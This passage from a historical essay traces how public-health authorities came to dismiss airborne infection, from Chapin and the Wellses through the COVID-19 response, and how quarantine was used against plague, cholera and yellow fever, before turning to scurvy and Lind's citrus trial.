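These are good arguments against smallpox drifting across a city, but they don't show that it can't drift across a room. On that point, Chapin cited about a dozen researchers who had found no bacteria in ordinary exhaled breath. He also argued that solid particles soon fall to the ground, "as one may easily note by observing a cloud of dust", but only fairly large particles do.

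Some evidence supported the other side. In the 1890s the German bacteriologist Carl Flügge and his team had volunteers rinse their mouths with a suspension of bacteria, then speak, cough or sneeze in rooms containing culture plates. *How did we get here* reports that colonies grew about 2 metres from the speakers, 4 metres from the coughers and 9 metres from the sneezers. The team waited up to five hours before collecting the plates, which gave small particles time to settle. A few years later the microbiologist M. H. Gordon gargled with similar bacteria and recited Shakespeare in an empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 metres away.

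Chapin knew about these experiments. According to Jimenez and colleagues, he accepted that germs could float for hours, but he thought that large, visible drops of spray better explained why people caught diseases at close quarters. He reasoned that germs weaken outside the body and that people who are close together have many chances to exchange saliva and mucus.

His other reason was practical. He wrote that nobody would bother to guard against contact if they thought the sickroom was full of floating germs, and that it would be "a great relief to most persons" to stop fearing the air. He had grounds for worrying about contact. At an international congress on tuberculosis in 1908, he had watched many of the speakers lick their fingers to turn pages, and the speakers in each section all drank from one glass. Under the earlier rule for precautions, Chapin was counting people's neglect of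 hygiene as part of C, the cost of warning them about the air. That is a fair reason to be careful about how to give a warning, but it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

Chapin was more cautious than many of his followers. He called his conclusions largely tentative, and the 1912 second edition of his book listed "the part played by air in the spread of disease" among the unsolved problems that deserved public money. But he also wrote that health officials were justified in discarding airborne infection as a working hypothesis, and others came to treat it as refuted. *Aerial Conveyance of Infectious Diseases* (The Hospital, 1914) reported that doctors in fever hospitals had been losing faith in airborne spread, mostly because of clinical experience they could not easily quantify. Chapin became president of the American Public Health Association in 1927, and officials used his book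 for decades.

### Drops that fall and drops that float

William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, and his wife Mildred, a physician, took up the question again in the 1930s. William saw that a drop of spray starts to evaporate as it falls. A large drop reaches the floor while it is still wet, but a small one dries out first and leaves a speck of residue, which can carry germs and may float for hours. In 1934 he put the boundary at a diameter of about 100 micrometres (µm), or a tenth of a millimetre. Scientists now usually call the floating particles aerosols.

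Stokes's law gives the speed at which a small particle falls through still air. In the form that *Modelling airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 using CARA* uses, it is

v = (ρ − ρ′) × g × D² / 18μ

where v is the speed, ρ and ρ′ are the densities of the particle and of air, g is the acceleration due to gravity, D is the particle's diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. Since the speed depends on the square of the diameter, a particle half as wide takes four times as long to fall. The table applies the formula to particles as dense as water that fall from about the height of a person's mouth.

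| Diameter (µm) | Falling speed | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 cm per second | 5 seconds |
| 30 | 2.7 cm per second | 55 seconds |
| 10 | 3 mm per second | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 0.8 mm per second | 33 minutes |
| 1 | 0.03 mm per second | 14 hours |

Real particles usually stay up longer than this. In the CARA model, a drop is assumed to shrink to 0.3 of its original diameter as it dries, so it then falls about 11 times more slowly. Room air also moves at a few centimetres per second or more, even with the windows shut, which is fast enough to carry particles of 30 µm and below.

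Aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out and thin out as they mix with the room's air. People nearby are therefore in the most danger whether a disease spreads by aerosols or by large drops. Chapin's followers overlooked this. Alexander Langmuir, who from 1949 ran the epidemiology branch of what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), described a study in which the military made its barracks less crowded. He expected this to make no difference if the diseases were airborne. Illness fell, and he took this as support for spread by large drops. Langmuir, who greatly admired Farr's law of elevation, had made much the same mistake as Farr by crediting one explanation for a pattern that another fitted just as well.

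A second error was about particle size. In the 1930s and 1940s, specialists in industrial health found that only particles of about 5 µm or less reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold. *How did we get here* suggests that later writers confused this figure with Wells's boundary between particles that float and particles that fall. Wells had set that boundary at a diameter 20 times larger. In July 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) was still advising that anything larger than 5 µm drops to the ground within a metre or two, although a 5 µm particle takes half an hour to reach the floor in still air.

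### Schoolchildren and guinea pigs

The Wellses also tried to show that airborne infection happened outside the laboratory. They installed ultraviolet lamps above children's heads in schools to kill germs in air that rose towards the ceiling. Measles and chickenpox fell sharply. Other researchers then got mixed results with the lamps in other schools, and in 1951 Langmuir called the use of such methods against natural disease "most disappointing".

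Jimenez and colleagues think the lamps failed in the later studies because the children also spent hours together in places without lamps, such as school buses. In the schools where the lamps worked, the children were indoors together only at school. If this explanation is right, the later trials showed that cleaning the air in one place does little for children who share air elsewhere, but they didn't show that measles isn't airborne. The Wellses also faced some colleagues who rejected airborne infection as a revival of the miasma theory.

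The decisive experiment tested whether tuberculosis could spread through the air. For two years, William Wells, the physician Richard Riley and their colleague Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to a colony of about 150 guinea pigs. The animals had no contact with the patients, and no large drop could have reached them through the pipes, but about three caught tuberculosis each month. A second group breathed air from the same ward after it had passed under ultraviolet light, and none caught it. The results came out by 1962.

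Researchers in Lima, Peru, later used guinea pigs to test ultraviolet lamps, a precaution hospitals could adopt against tuberculosis. *Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission* reports that they drew air from a hospital ward to the animals for 535 days, running the lamps and mixing fans in the ward on alternate cycles. Of the animals that breathed untreated air, 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed the ward's air only while the lamps were on.

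Even after 1962, specialists accepted other diseases as airborne only one at a time, and only after ruling out every other explanation. They did not accept measles and chickenpox as airborne until the 1980s. When smallpox spread through a German hospital in 1970, the investigators concluded that it had travelled through the air, "a possibility against which all of the investigators were initially prejudiced". Specialists did not apply the same standard to large drops. Jimenez and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found no direct evidence that large drops were the route of any disease.

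Most health workers believed smallpox spread in large drops, though it was probably airborne more often than they thought. The mistake did not matter in this case because patients became infectious only once they were visibly ill, and by then they were usually too sick to move around much. Health workers could therefore eradicate the disease by finding patients, isolating them and vaccinating the people around them.

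### From healthy air to comfortable air

Fear of bad air had shaped Victorian buildings. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, in Social Science Space's *There’s Something in the Air, Part 2* (2024), mentions hospital wards with high ceilings and large windows on opposite sides, and elementary schools built on the same principles after 1870. In 1895 a professional society of American engineers adopted a minimum of 30 cubic feet of outdoor air per person per minute, or about 14 litres per second, following the physician John Shaw Billings, who was concerned about the spread of disease. Chicago passed an ordinance in 1910 that required ventilation in workplaces, public buildings and streetcars. During the influenza pandemic of 1918 the city kept theatres and dance halls shut until their owners had improved the ventilation. The city reopened within six weeks and had no second wave, though there may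 have been other reasons for that.

As doctors stopped worrying about infected air, engineers began to design for comfort. In the 1930s Constantin Yaglou, at Harvard, asked people to sniff the air of occupied rooms and worked out how much fresh air would keep body odour tolerable. People were again judging air by its smell, but now only as a sign of discomfort. By 1946 the American standard had fallen to about 10 cubic feet per minute per person. After the oil crisis of the 1970s engineers also wanted to save energy, and in 1981 they cut the minimum for offices without smokers to 5. They raised it to at least 15 in 1989, after many complaints about stuffy buildings.

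These changes could matter a great deal for an airborne disease. If only fresh air removes an aerosol from a room, cutting the supply from 30 cubic feet per minute to 5 makes the aerosol six times as concentrated. The real increase is smaller because some particles settle and some germs die. Many hospital wards kept their high ventilation standards. Jimenez and colleagues point out that many infection-control specialists work in such places, where airborne infection is less common than elsewhere.

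### COVID-19

On 11 February 2020, the head of the WHO told a press conference that the new coronavirus was airborne, then took it back. He said he had used "the military word" and meant that the virus spread by droplets. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* attributes the remark to the WHO's role in advising on biological weapons. Experts in that field treat an unknown respiratory germ as airborne until they have firm evidence that it isn't. For a natural outbreak, the WHO started by assuming that the germ was not airborne.

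A month later, on 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington, rehearsed for two and a half hours. One had what seemed to be a cold. Local health officials later counted 52 others who had fallen ill, 32 of whom had tested positive, and two members of the choir died. The singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so the officials could not rule out contact or large drops. But one person infected up to 87% of the others in an evening, and large drops or dirty hands seem unlikely to have reached so many of them.

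On 28 March the WHO posted on social media, "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", and called claims to the contrary misinformation. Its motive was understandable, because protective equipment was scarce worldwide and officials in some countries were wearing full protective suits to inspect outbreaks. But the evidence did not support a flat denial. In Wuhan, far fewer health workers had become infected once hospitals took full precautions against an airborne disease.

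Because officials believed that the virus spread in large drops, they advised people to wash their hands, disinfect surfaces and stay a metre or two apart. Keeping apart worked to some extent, because it also reduces exposure to aerosols. Problems arose when officials used the wrong mechanism to choose further precautions. Schools and other institutions spent billions of dollars on plastic screens, which block large drops but can trap aerosols, and Jimenez and colleagues cite evidence that screens at the sides of desks increased transmission. Like the flushing of London's sewers, those screens added to the harm they were meant to prevent. Many institutions neglected to open their windows, which would have cost very little and been worth doing even if there had been only a small chance that the virus was airborne.

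In July 2020, 239 scientists wrote to public health agencies urging them to recognise airborne transmission. The WHO conceded that month that airborne spread was possible, promoted ventilation in November, and accepted in April 2021 that aerosols were important. Its website did not plainly describe the virus as airborne until December 2021. The CDC acknowledged airborne spread in September 2020, withdrew the statement three days later, and did not accept the importance of inhaled aerosols until May 2021.

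In April 2024 the WHO published a report on terminology, developed with health agencies from several parts of the world. The report replaced "droplets" and "aerosols" with a single term, "infectious respiratory particles", and dropped the 5 µm boundary. It distinguished particles that people inhale, at any distance, from particles that land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth. The report was largely consistent with Wells's views.

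Jimenez and colleagues blame the delay largely on the tradition that Chapin started. Several of them had argued publicly in 2020 that the virus was airborne, so they were describing a dispute they had taken part in. They also acknowledge other causes, such as the cost of better masks and ventilation, and the embarrassment of having called a true claim misinformation. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, but the 5 µm error is difficult to explain without the tradition. The error survived for decades in official guidance, although Wells had published the correct figure in 1934.

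### Whether miasma theory was right about air

Some campaigners for cleaner indoor air have presented themselves as heirs to the miasma theory. Dingwall thinks this is bad history. Greek and Roman writers, he argues, thought of air as part of a place's character, and as dangerous mainly to newcomers. Victorian miasmatists feared vapour from rotting matter. Neither group was thinking of a specific germ that one person breathes out and another breathes in. In his view, germ theory won fairly, after a long struggle, because it explained infectious disease better.

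He is right about the theory. Florence Nightingale, whom campaigners often quote, insisted that infection acts through the air, but she denied in the same passage that contagion existed. COVID-19 is both airborne and contagious, so her view fits only half of what is now known about it. The contingent contagionists, who combined contagion with impure air, came much closer to the current understanding. By the 1880s Nightingale had accepted germ theory and was telling nurses to wash their hands in chlorinated soda. Jimenez and colleagues do not defend the miasma theory either, and say that the new understanding is not a return to it.

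The complaint that public health gave up useful precautions after germ theory is well founded. Nightingale's wards had open windows and widely spaced beds, which both protect people against airborne germs whatever the designer believes. Germ theory did not require anyone to abandon these precautions, and Flügge, a germ theorist, recommended ventilation against tuberculosis. Chapin and his followers dropped the idea of infected air because miasmatists had been wrong about cholera, malaria and yellow fever, but those errors were weak evidence about how measles or influenza spread.

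Dingwall also doubts that filtering viruses from the air of ordinary buildings would be worthwhile. He objects that much of the case rests on how particles move in experiments, and that hardly anyone has tested the controls by deliberately trying to infect people. The guinea pig experiments partly address his objection, since the animals caught tuberculosis from the air of real wards and ultraviolet light protected them. But this evidence comes from animals, and tuberculosis is caused by a bacterium rather than a virus. The mixed results from the Wellses' lamps are another reason for caution, because a school that pays for clean air may see little benefit if its pupils go home together on a crowded bus.

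## Quarantine before anyone knew of germs

Unlike sewers and open windows, which were meant to counter unhealthy places, quarantine was meant to guard against people and goods arriving from elsewhere. Cities adopted it against plague more than 500 years before anyone identified the bacterium that causes the disease.

### Why forty days

On 27 July 1377 the council of Ragusa (now Dubrovnik), a trading city on the Adriatic, passed the first known quarantine law. Roos (2020), in *Social Distancing and Quarantine Were Used in Medieval Times*, reports that travellers from places with plague had to wait a month before entering, either on Mrkan, an uninhabited islet, or in Cavtat, where the caravan road ended. The law's stated purpose was "disinfection". *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era* adds that anyone from Ragusa who visited the people in isolation, or took them food without permission,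 had to stay there for 30 days too. The councillors evidently thought that one person could catch plague from another.

Marseille set its quarantine at 40 days in 1383, according to *Osler and the Infected Letter*, and this became the usual period. In 1423 Venice opened the first permanent plague hospital, or lazaretto, on an island in its lagoon.

Europeans at the time held several beliefs about plague at once. Almost all physicians blamed the Black Death of 1347–52 on the stars, but *Scraps*, a note in an old medical journal, says that they also recognised contagion. Most people thought that God sent plague as a punishment. The prevailing medical theory blamed miasma, but *Monitoring migrations* (Pešalj, 2019) explains that miasma was thought to stick to people, animals and goods. A physician who believed that plague arose from rotting matter in Egypt could therefore still want to keep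 Egyptian cotton out of Venice.

Nobody knows for certain why officials settled on forty days. Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, lists several possible reasons, including ancient Greek ideas about acute illness and numbers, the forty days Jesus spent in the desert, and the time that miasma supposedly needed to leave bodies and goods. Stevens Crawshaw (2021), in *A sense of time*, emphasises religion. During the plague of the 1570s, Carlo Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, told fathers to treat quarantine as another Lent and spend it in prayer with their families.

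A priest, a contagionist and a miasmatist could all support the same rule. Their agreement was poor evidence that forty days was the right length, since none of them had measured how long plague took to appear. But it let a city act without first settling what plague was. Officials also varied the length. Venetians who quarantined at home stayed there for 8, 14, 22 or 40 days, depending on how much contact they seemed to have had with the disease.

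Some observers tested the theories against each other. In 1576 advisers urged the Venetian government to confine the whole city for fifteen days. They argued that plague must be spreading through contact, because the air was better than it had ever been. In nearby Padua, the writer Alessandro Canobbio noticed that plague grew worse in the clear, dry air of June and faded in a warm, damp and misty autumn, when bad air should have made it worse. He took this as proof that God had sent the plague. Both observations counted against miasma, but neither established another cause.

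### Ships, bales and letters

A ship's captain carried a bill of health, a certificate describing health conditions in the port he had left. There were three grades, according to the Austrian Science Fund FWF's account of research by the historian Christian Promitzer. A clean bill meant no suspicion of plague, a tainted one meant a possible outbreak in the port of origin, and a foul one meant plague on board.

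When a suspect ship reached Venice, officers took the captain to the health magistrate's office, where he answered questions through a window. Tognotti points out that the window, meant to protect against "pestilential air", also kept the magistrate from breathing in droplets from an infected captain. If the answers raised suspicion, the ship went to the quarantine station for forty days. One of the city's two plague islands was supposed to have four sections, with groups spending ten days in each, so that new arrivals never mixed with people who had nearly finished. Stevens Crawshaw doubts that this arrangement survived the worst epidemics.

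Workers meanwhile unloaded and aired the cargo. They took most care with wool, yarn, cloth, leather, wigs and blankets, which they thought most likely to transmit plague. They put wax and sponges in running water for 48 hours. At Zemun, opposite Belgrade, Habsburg officials punctured and fumigated letters and had traders soak their coins in vinegar.

The Habsburg stations also tested goods on their own staff. Servants put their arms inside bales of cotton and wool, or slept on packages of fur, to see whether they fell ill. In February 1768, three servants at Zemun caught bubonic plague after sleeping on sheep fleeces. The test was cruel, but it showed that those fleeces were dangerous before anyone sold them.

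### The Habsburg cordon

A sanitary cordon is a guarded line that people and goods may cross only under health controls. Governments normally set one up when plague approached and removed it afterwards because it hurt trade. The Habsburgs wanted protection from plague and more trade with the Ottoman Empire, where plague was almost always present. Their temporary cordons had failed to keep plague out of Vienna in 1712, and each new one interrupted business. Between 1726 and 1728, they made the controls along the Ottoman border permanent. Merchants could then cross in most years after a waiting period.

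Officials set the length of the quarantine according to news from the Ottoman side. The table gives the standard periods and the shorter ones that Emperor Joseph II introduced for people in 1785.

| News from the Ottoman provinces | Days for people before 1785 | Days for people from 1785 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 21 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 28 | 10 |
| Plague | 42, or a closed border | 20 |

The Habsburgs imposed stricter precautions when plague was more likely. This required good information, and many of the people who supplied it had reasons to lie. Travellers hid outbreaks to avoid a longer wait. An Ottoman official at Kladovo tried to suppress news of plague in 1759 to protect his customs income. Some merchants invented outbreaks because a closed border raised the price of goods already across it.

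The Habsburgs therefore sent spies. In November 1755 Johann Paitsch, who ran the station at Pančevo, heard rumours of plague around Niš and Sofia. He gave Dimo Sifkovith money to pose as a merchant and sent him through both cities and on to Thessaloniki. Sifkovith returned in January and reported no sign of plague. Delaying every trader for two more weeks would probably have cost far more than his trip.

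The system's rules could also depart from the evidence. In 1766 officials ordered up to 84 days of quarantine for cotton and wool, or 168 at some crossings when plague was nearby. Three years later they admitted that this was absurd, since Habsburg physicians agreed that symptoms appeared within 21 days of contact. Some miasmatists made the opposite mistake. According to instructions from 1739 for staff in plague-stricken Belgrade, thorough cleaning destroyed the poison completely, and quarantine afterwards merely satisfied popular superstition.

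The reform of 1785 came from Adam Chenot, a physician who had watched cases of plague develop in the border stations. He concluded that people caught it only from the sick or their recently worn clothes, and that much shorter waits would be enough. Vienna's medical faculty rejected his proposal six times before Joseph II imposed a compromise. The stations had thus provided evidence about plague as well as protecting people from it, as Alan Randall recommends for precautions in general.

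### How plague spreads

The plague bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which Alexandre Yersin identified in 1894, infects rodents and reaches people mainly through flea bites. Vicentini, Manfredini and colleagues note in *Empirical “integrated disease management” in Ferrara during the Italian Plague (1629-1631)* that people can also catch it by touching infected tissue or by breathing in droplets from someone with pneumonic plague, which attacks the lungs. Researchers still disagree about which insects mattered most in Europe. The traditional answer is rat fleas, but some recent studies suggest human fleas and body lice.

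Forty days was longer than the incubation period of plague, and Tognotti adds that it gave infected fleas time to die. Officials were also sensible to pay attention to cloth, wool and fur, because fleas can travel in them. They believed that these materials held miasma, but someone looking for fleas would have picked out much the same goods. Washing and fumigating cloth could also kill fleas, though soaking coins in vinegar probably achieved very little.

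The main gap in rules about people and cargo was that they didn't stop rats, which could leave a ship while the passengers waited on an island. Confining the sick with their families was also risky. The historian Romola Davenport, in *When we don’t have a cure or a vaccine, what works?* (2025), thinks that the English practice of boarding up whole households probably increased deaths inside them.

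### Ferrara and its neighbours

Quarantine often failed to keep plague out. Ragusa had serious outbreaks in 1391 and 1397, within twenty years of its quarantine law. Venice, which had the most elaborate system in Europe, lost almost a third of its people in the Italian plague of 1629–31.

Ferrara, a city between Venice and Bologna, did much better. It had lost 20,000 people to plague in 1528, but it escaped in 1576, when plague struck its neighbours, and again in 1630. Vicentini and Contini collected the figures for the 1630 epidemic in *Control measures of a 400-year-old plague epidemic*.

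| City | Population | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verona | about 54,000 | 32,895 | 61% |
| Modena | 20,000 | 12,000 | 60% |
| Milan | 150,000 | 86,000 | 57% |
| Padua | 31,000 | 16,000 | 52% |
| Venice | 150,000 | 46,490 | 31% |
| Bologna | 61,691 | 13,398 | 22% |

*The figures for Verona and Milan include deaths from other diseases, and the old sources often disagree.*

In Ferrara, a city of 32,000, about 20 people died each week. That is roughly 3% a year, which was normal.

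The city kept only two gates open and posted guards at them. At the highest level of alert, a traveller's pass had to give his age, height and hair as well as his name. Ferrara also prepared early. It chose an island for a lazaretto in November 1629, six months before its first suspected cases. One of these was Bartolomeo Rossi, a postal worker who died in May 1630 with signs of plague. Some officials hesitated, because announcing plague would frighten people and end the city's trade with its neighbours. Others suggested Rossi had died of syphilis. The authorities moved his household to a lazaretto anyway, and seven people from the house died.

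Ferrara's rules also drew on a sixteenth-century guide by the physician Pedro Castagno. He never mentioned rats, but he warned that dogs, cats, pigs and chickens could carry plague from house to house, and all four can carry fleas.

However, historians study Ferrara because it escaped, and a city could escape by luck. Padua, Verona and Milan also opened lazarettos during their severe epidemics. Ferrara may have fared better because it acted faster. Canobbio complained that Padua had failed to take the right measures at the start of the plague of the 1570s, and that taking them later did little good. There is also some evidence from Ferrara's own territory. In August 1630 people at Pontelagoscuro, a river port about five kilometres from the city, concealed a suspicious case to protect their trade, and 150 people died. Vicentini and Contini say that officials in the border towns generally paid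 more attention to trade than to health. Two of those towns, Cento and Lugo, lost about 6,000 people each.

### Marseille and the borders of the Ottoman Empire

The last great plague in western Europe began in Marseille in 1720. Platform's *The Art of Plague and Panic* reports that most people in the city blamed bales of cloth from Anatolia, which had come ashore without a proper quarantine. About 45,000 people died in Marseille, around half its population, and the region's death toll may have reached 126,000.

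The French crown then put a military cordon around Provence, part of it a stone wall that still stands in places, and most of France escaped. This is better evidence for quarantine than the fact that plague got in after someone broke the rules, because supporters of quarantine could blame a breach whenever plague got in, just as Farr could blame foul air for any harm that came from foul water.

The Habsburg lands had no major outbreaks of plague between the founding of their permanent border cordon and 1737, when war with the Ottomans broke up the cordon. Plague then spread through Hungary and reached Buda in 1739. The war could have caused this in other ways, since armies and refugees carry disease, so a comparison with Venetian Dalmatia is a better test of the cordon. Dalmatia also bordered Ottoman Bosnia, but the Venetians relied on armed escorts for caravans in healthy times and drew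 a cordon only when they heard of plague. Dalmatia had epidemics in 1731, 1733, 1763–64, 1766, 1771 and 1783–84. When plague spread through Bosnia in 1763, the Habsburgs closed their border with the province. Plague reached Dalmatia that winter, and in September 1764 the empress Maria Theresa ordered prayers of thanks that her own lands had been spared.

The Ottomans introduced quarantine themselves in 1838. Plague had been almost constantly present in their empire since about 1570, but it disappeared from the Balkans in 1840, Syria in 1842, Anatolia in 1843 and Egypt in 1844. The timing suggests that quarantine helped, but doesn't prove it. Plague has died out before for reasons nobody understands, and the economic research network CEPR lists its disappearance between pandemics among the main puzzles about the disease.

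The historian Paul Slack once argued that Britain became free of plague after the 1660s because of stricter quarantine at its ports and better control on the continent. He has since become more cautious about Europe as a whole. In *The last great plagues in Europe*, Slack (2021) cites early results from DNA studies of the remains of probable plague victims. These suggest that new strains were still arriving from the east in the eighteenth century, but that others had probably been in western Europe for over a century. If so, guarding the frontier cannot by itself have rid Europe of plague. Slack still thinks quarantine may well have protected much of France in 1720 and parts of Germany a decade earlier, and that many such measures together made plague less likely to return.

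Davenport thinks the genetic evidence on Britain supports the older view that ships repeatedly brought plague in. That could be true even if the bacterium already lived on the continent, in which case port quarantine could do more for Britain than for the continent.

### Smallpox in southern England

Davenport's best evidence for local precautions comes from smallpox, which spread mainly through the air between people. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries it caused about 8% of deaths in the villages and small towns of northern England but about 4% in the south. One would expect the reverse, because the south was more crowded.

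The ages of the victims suggest an explanation. Survivors of smallpox were immune for life. In the north, children under ten made up 90 to 95% of smallpox deaths, so almost everyone must have caught it young. In the south, adults made up 20 to 100% of smallpox deaths, depending on the place, so many people there must have grown up without being exposed to it. Southern parishes closed fairs and markets when smallpox was nearby and isolated patients in pest houses, small hospitals that many of them had first used for plague. Davenport considered other explanations, such as differences in record-keeping, settlement patterns or accidental exposure to cowpox, but statistical tests did not support them.

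She thinks that southern communities may have halved their smallpox deaths in this way, with help from inoculation in the later eighteenth century. Parishes that did nothing benefited too, because their neighbours kept the disease from circulating. The same precautions would probably have failed against measles, which is far more infectious.

### What quarantine cost

Plague was so deadly that even an unreliable precaution could prevent many deaths. Suppose a port had a 1% chance each year of an epidemic like the one in Marseille, and quarantine halved the expected deaths. By the earlier rule, quarantine would prevent 0.01 × 0.5 × 45,000 = 225 expected deaths a year in that city alone.

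Merchants paid much of the cost of quarantine. On the Habsburg border they lost time and paid to have their goods cleaned, and in 1821 the stations made a profit of 119,388 guldens for the treasury. City-wide quarantines were far more expensive for governments. Stevens Crawshaw's *Quarantine* cites research showing that Florence supplied the basic needs of more than 30,000 people, about half its population, during the quarantine of 1630–31.

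Poorer people often suffered most. When the Habsburgs closed the Bosnian border in 1763, they cut off the grain that fed Lika, a poor frontier district. Officials in Vienna decided that "it is better to have food shortages" than plague, and promised compensation from the treasury. The closure seems to have protected Habsburg lands from plague, but it caused severe hunger in Lika, and the local commander feared that the whole population might leave for Bosnia or Dalmatia. In Marseille, the authorities made convicts and enslaved rowers clear up after the epidemic, promising them freedom in return.

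Quarantine also gave officials great power over individuals. Ferrara put gallows at its gates, and anyone who killed a person caught sneaking in could escape punishment. In London, where people expected plague to arrive from Marseille, there was a public outcry against a law that would have isolated the sick and posted guards around the city. *Perceptions of plague in eighteenth-century Europe* (Slack, 2021) shows that governments agreed on strict quarantine while physicians argued over whether plague was contagious and whether such cruelty did any good. By the end of the century, some critics thought it might be better to let plague run its course. That was probably bad advice for plague, but the critics had a stronger case with the diseases that frightened Europe next.

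### Cholera, yellow fever and the case against contagion

When cholera reached Europe around 1830, officials used the methods they knew from plague. They turned away ships from infected regions, forced the sick into lazarettos and quarantined travellers. In Naples in 1836, they restricted the movements of beggars and prostitutes, whom they regarded as carriers. Cholera still spread across the continent. Sardinia was the only Italian region to escape the epidemic of 1835–36, because armed men guarded its coast with orders to stop anyone from landing.

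To keep cholera out, a land cordon had to stop almost every infected traveller, but many people who carry cholera never look ill. Once a single carrier's waste reached a town's drinking water, isolating patients could do little to protect the people who drank it. Sardinia could keep nearly everyone out, but few other places could.

Quarantine failed against yellow fever for a different reason. A mosquito that bites a patient can later infect someone who has never been near him, so keeping healthy people away from the sick gave little protection. Stopping a ship might still help if it kept infected passengers and mosquitoes offshore. The colony of Massachusetts barred ships from the West Indies over yellow fever as early as 1647. But inspectors were looking for sick people and dirty goods, not mosquitoes.

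These failures strengthened the anticontagionists, who denied that such diseases passed from person to person. In *An Anniversary Oration on the Subject of Quarantines*, an early attack on the practice, the American physician Caldwell urged the Philadelphia Medical Society to correct the errors of the state's legislators and called his campaign a "war against error and prejudice". Later opponents argued that quarantine was useless, damaged trade, and gave people a false sense of security that kept them from taking better precautions.

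The last of these arguments was a good one, since towns would have gained much more from clean water than from a cordon. Quarantine did little good against cholera because separating people did not block the main way the disease spread. The anticontagionists were wrong to infer from this failure that cholera wasn't contagious. Their opponents wrongly expected quarantine to work against anything contagious because it had worked against plague.

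From the 1820s England and Austria relaxed compulsory isolation and relied more on sanitation. According to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, contemporaries called this the "English" system, and its supporters justified it by blaming disease on miasma. The theory also suited a trading nation. In 1851 twelve European countries met in Paris to agree on common rules and reduce quarantines. At this and later conferences Britain led the calls for abolition, while southern countries, which were more exposed, resisted. Yet Britain tightened quarantines in Gibraltar, Malta and Corfu while trying to reduce them around the English Channel. On the Balearic Islands, town councils kept drawing cordons against cholera and yellow fever at their own expense, despite a Spanish law of 1855 meant to limit them. They may have been right, since a cordon could work on a small island.

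The argument continued for decades because both sides sought one policy for all epidemic diseases. It became easier to settle once researchers identified the causes of cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments began to treat the three separately. After plague broke out in Porto in 1899, Portugal limited detention at the Lisbon lazaretto to the incubation period of the relevant disease, and began killing rats and mosquitoes. An international convention of 1903 revised the rules for other countries based on the same discoveries.

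## Scurvy and the belief that acid prevents it

Quarantine worked against plague but failed when officials used it against diseases that spread differently. With scurvy, the remedy changed rather than the disease. Lemon juice almost rid the Royal Navy of scurvy after 1795. In the 1860s the navy switched to lime juice, which seemed equivalent, and by 1900 some doctors doubted that any juice prevented the disease.

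People get scurvy when they go for months without enough vitamin C. Their gums rot, spots appear on their skin, and they grow weak and may die. Sailors who lived on salted meat and biscuit suffered most. Nutrition scientist Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953) quotes the Elizabethan admiral Richard Hawkins, who thought scurvy had killed ten thousand men in his twenty years at sea. The best remedy he had seen was sour oranges and lemons. In 1600 four ships left England to establish the East India Company. The crew of one drank lemon juice every day and stayed well, while 105 men on the other three died of scurvy.

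### Lind's twelve sailors

On 20 May 1747, James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, began comparing six remedies on twelve patients. Lind described the trial in *A Treatise of the Scurvy* (1753). He chose men whose cases were "as similar as I could have them", kept them in one part of the ship and fed them the same meals. Two men took each remedy for a fortnight, but the fruit ran out after six days.

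| Daily treatment | Strongly acidic? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two oranges and a lemon | Yes | One man fit for duty after six days, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A quart of cider | No | Some improvement in gums, strength and appetite |
| Elixir of vitriol (dilute sulphuric acid) | Yes | Cleaner mouths, but no other benefit |
| Vinegar | Yes | No remarkable change |
| Half a pint of sea water | No | No remarkable change |
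| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarinds | Yes | No remarkable change |

Eight of the twelve men took something strongly acidic every day, but only the two who ate fruit recovered. The trial was tiny, but it gave fairly direct evidence that acid alone did not cure scurvy.

Lind concluded that oranges and lemons were the most effective remedies for scurvy at sea, but he gave this finding little emphasis. The James Lind Library's *Who was James Lind?* notes that the trial takes up four pages of his 450-page book, with no heading of its own, and that Lind never plainly called citrus juice a cure. He thought scurvy was a disease of faulty digestion, with foul air and lack of exercise among its causes. He also had some evidence against blaming diet alone. He recalled that scurvy broke out in the Channel fleet less than six weeks after it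 left Plymouth, where the men could get plenty of greens. Within two months, at least 400 of the 4,000 men were badly affected. *James Lind's Treatise of the Scurvy (1753)* (2002) argues that the trial looks much less decisive when read with the rest of the book, which suggests that the disease baffled Lind.

Some historians suspect that Lind invented the trial, because his patients do not appear on the ship's sick list. Even a genuine trial could show only which of the six remedies worked. It could not show what in the fruit cured scurvy, which Lind needed to know when he tried to make the fruit easier to carry.

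Lind's method was to heat the juice for several hours in a basin set in nearly boiling water, until it became a syrup. He promised that this would preserve "the acid, and virtues" of twelve dozen lemons or oranges in a quart bottle for several years. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy* (1975), followed the recipe and measured the vitamin C. Half was lost during heating, and 87% was gone after 28 days in storage. By then the syrup from 25 oranges contained about 50 mg, enough to protect one man for five to ten days. Captain Cook tried such syrups at sea and did not think highly of them.

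Hughes found the same problem with other remedies that Lind recommended. Pickled onions contained no measurable vitamin C, and gooseberries bottled by Lind's method lost all of theirs within five weeks. Lind evidently hadn't tested these remedies, although he had written that he would propose nothing "dictated merely from theory".

### Lemon juice for every sailor

The naval physician Gilbert Blane did more than Lind to get lemon juice onto ships. According to Hektoen International, a West Indies fleet that followed his advice lost nobody to scurvy between December 1781 and May 1782, but the Admiralty rejected his proposals for the whole navy, partly because lemons were too expensive. In 1794 HMS *Suffolk* sailed from England to Madras in 23 weeks. Each man drank two-thirds of an ounce of lemon juice a day in his grog, and the crew arrived free of scurvy.

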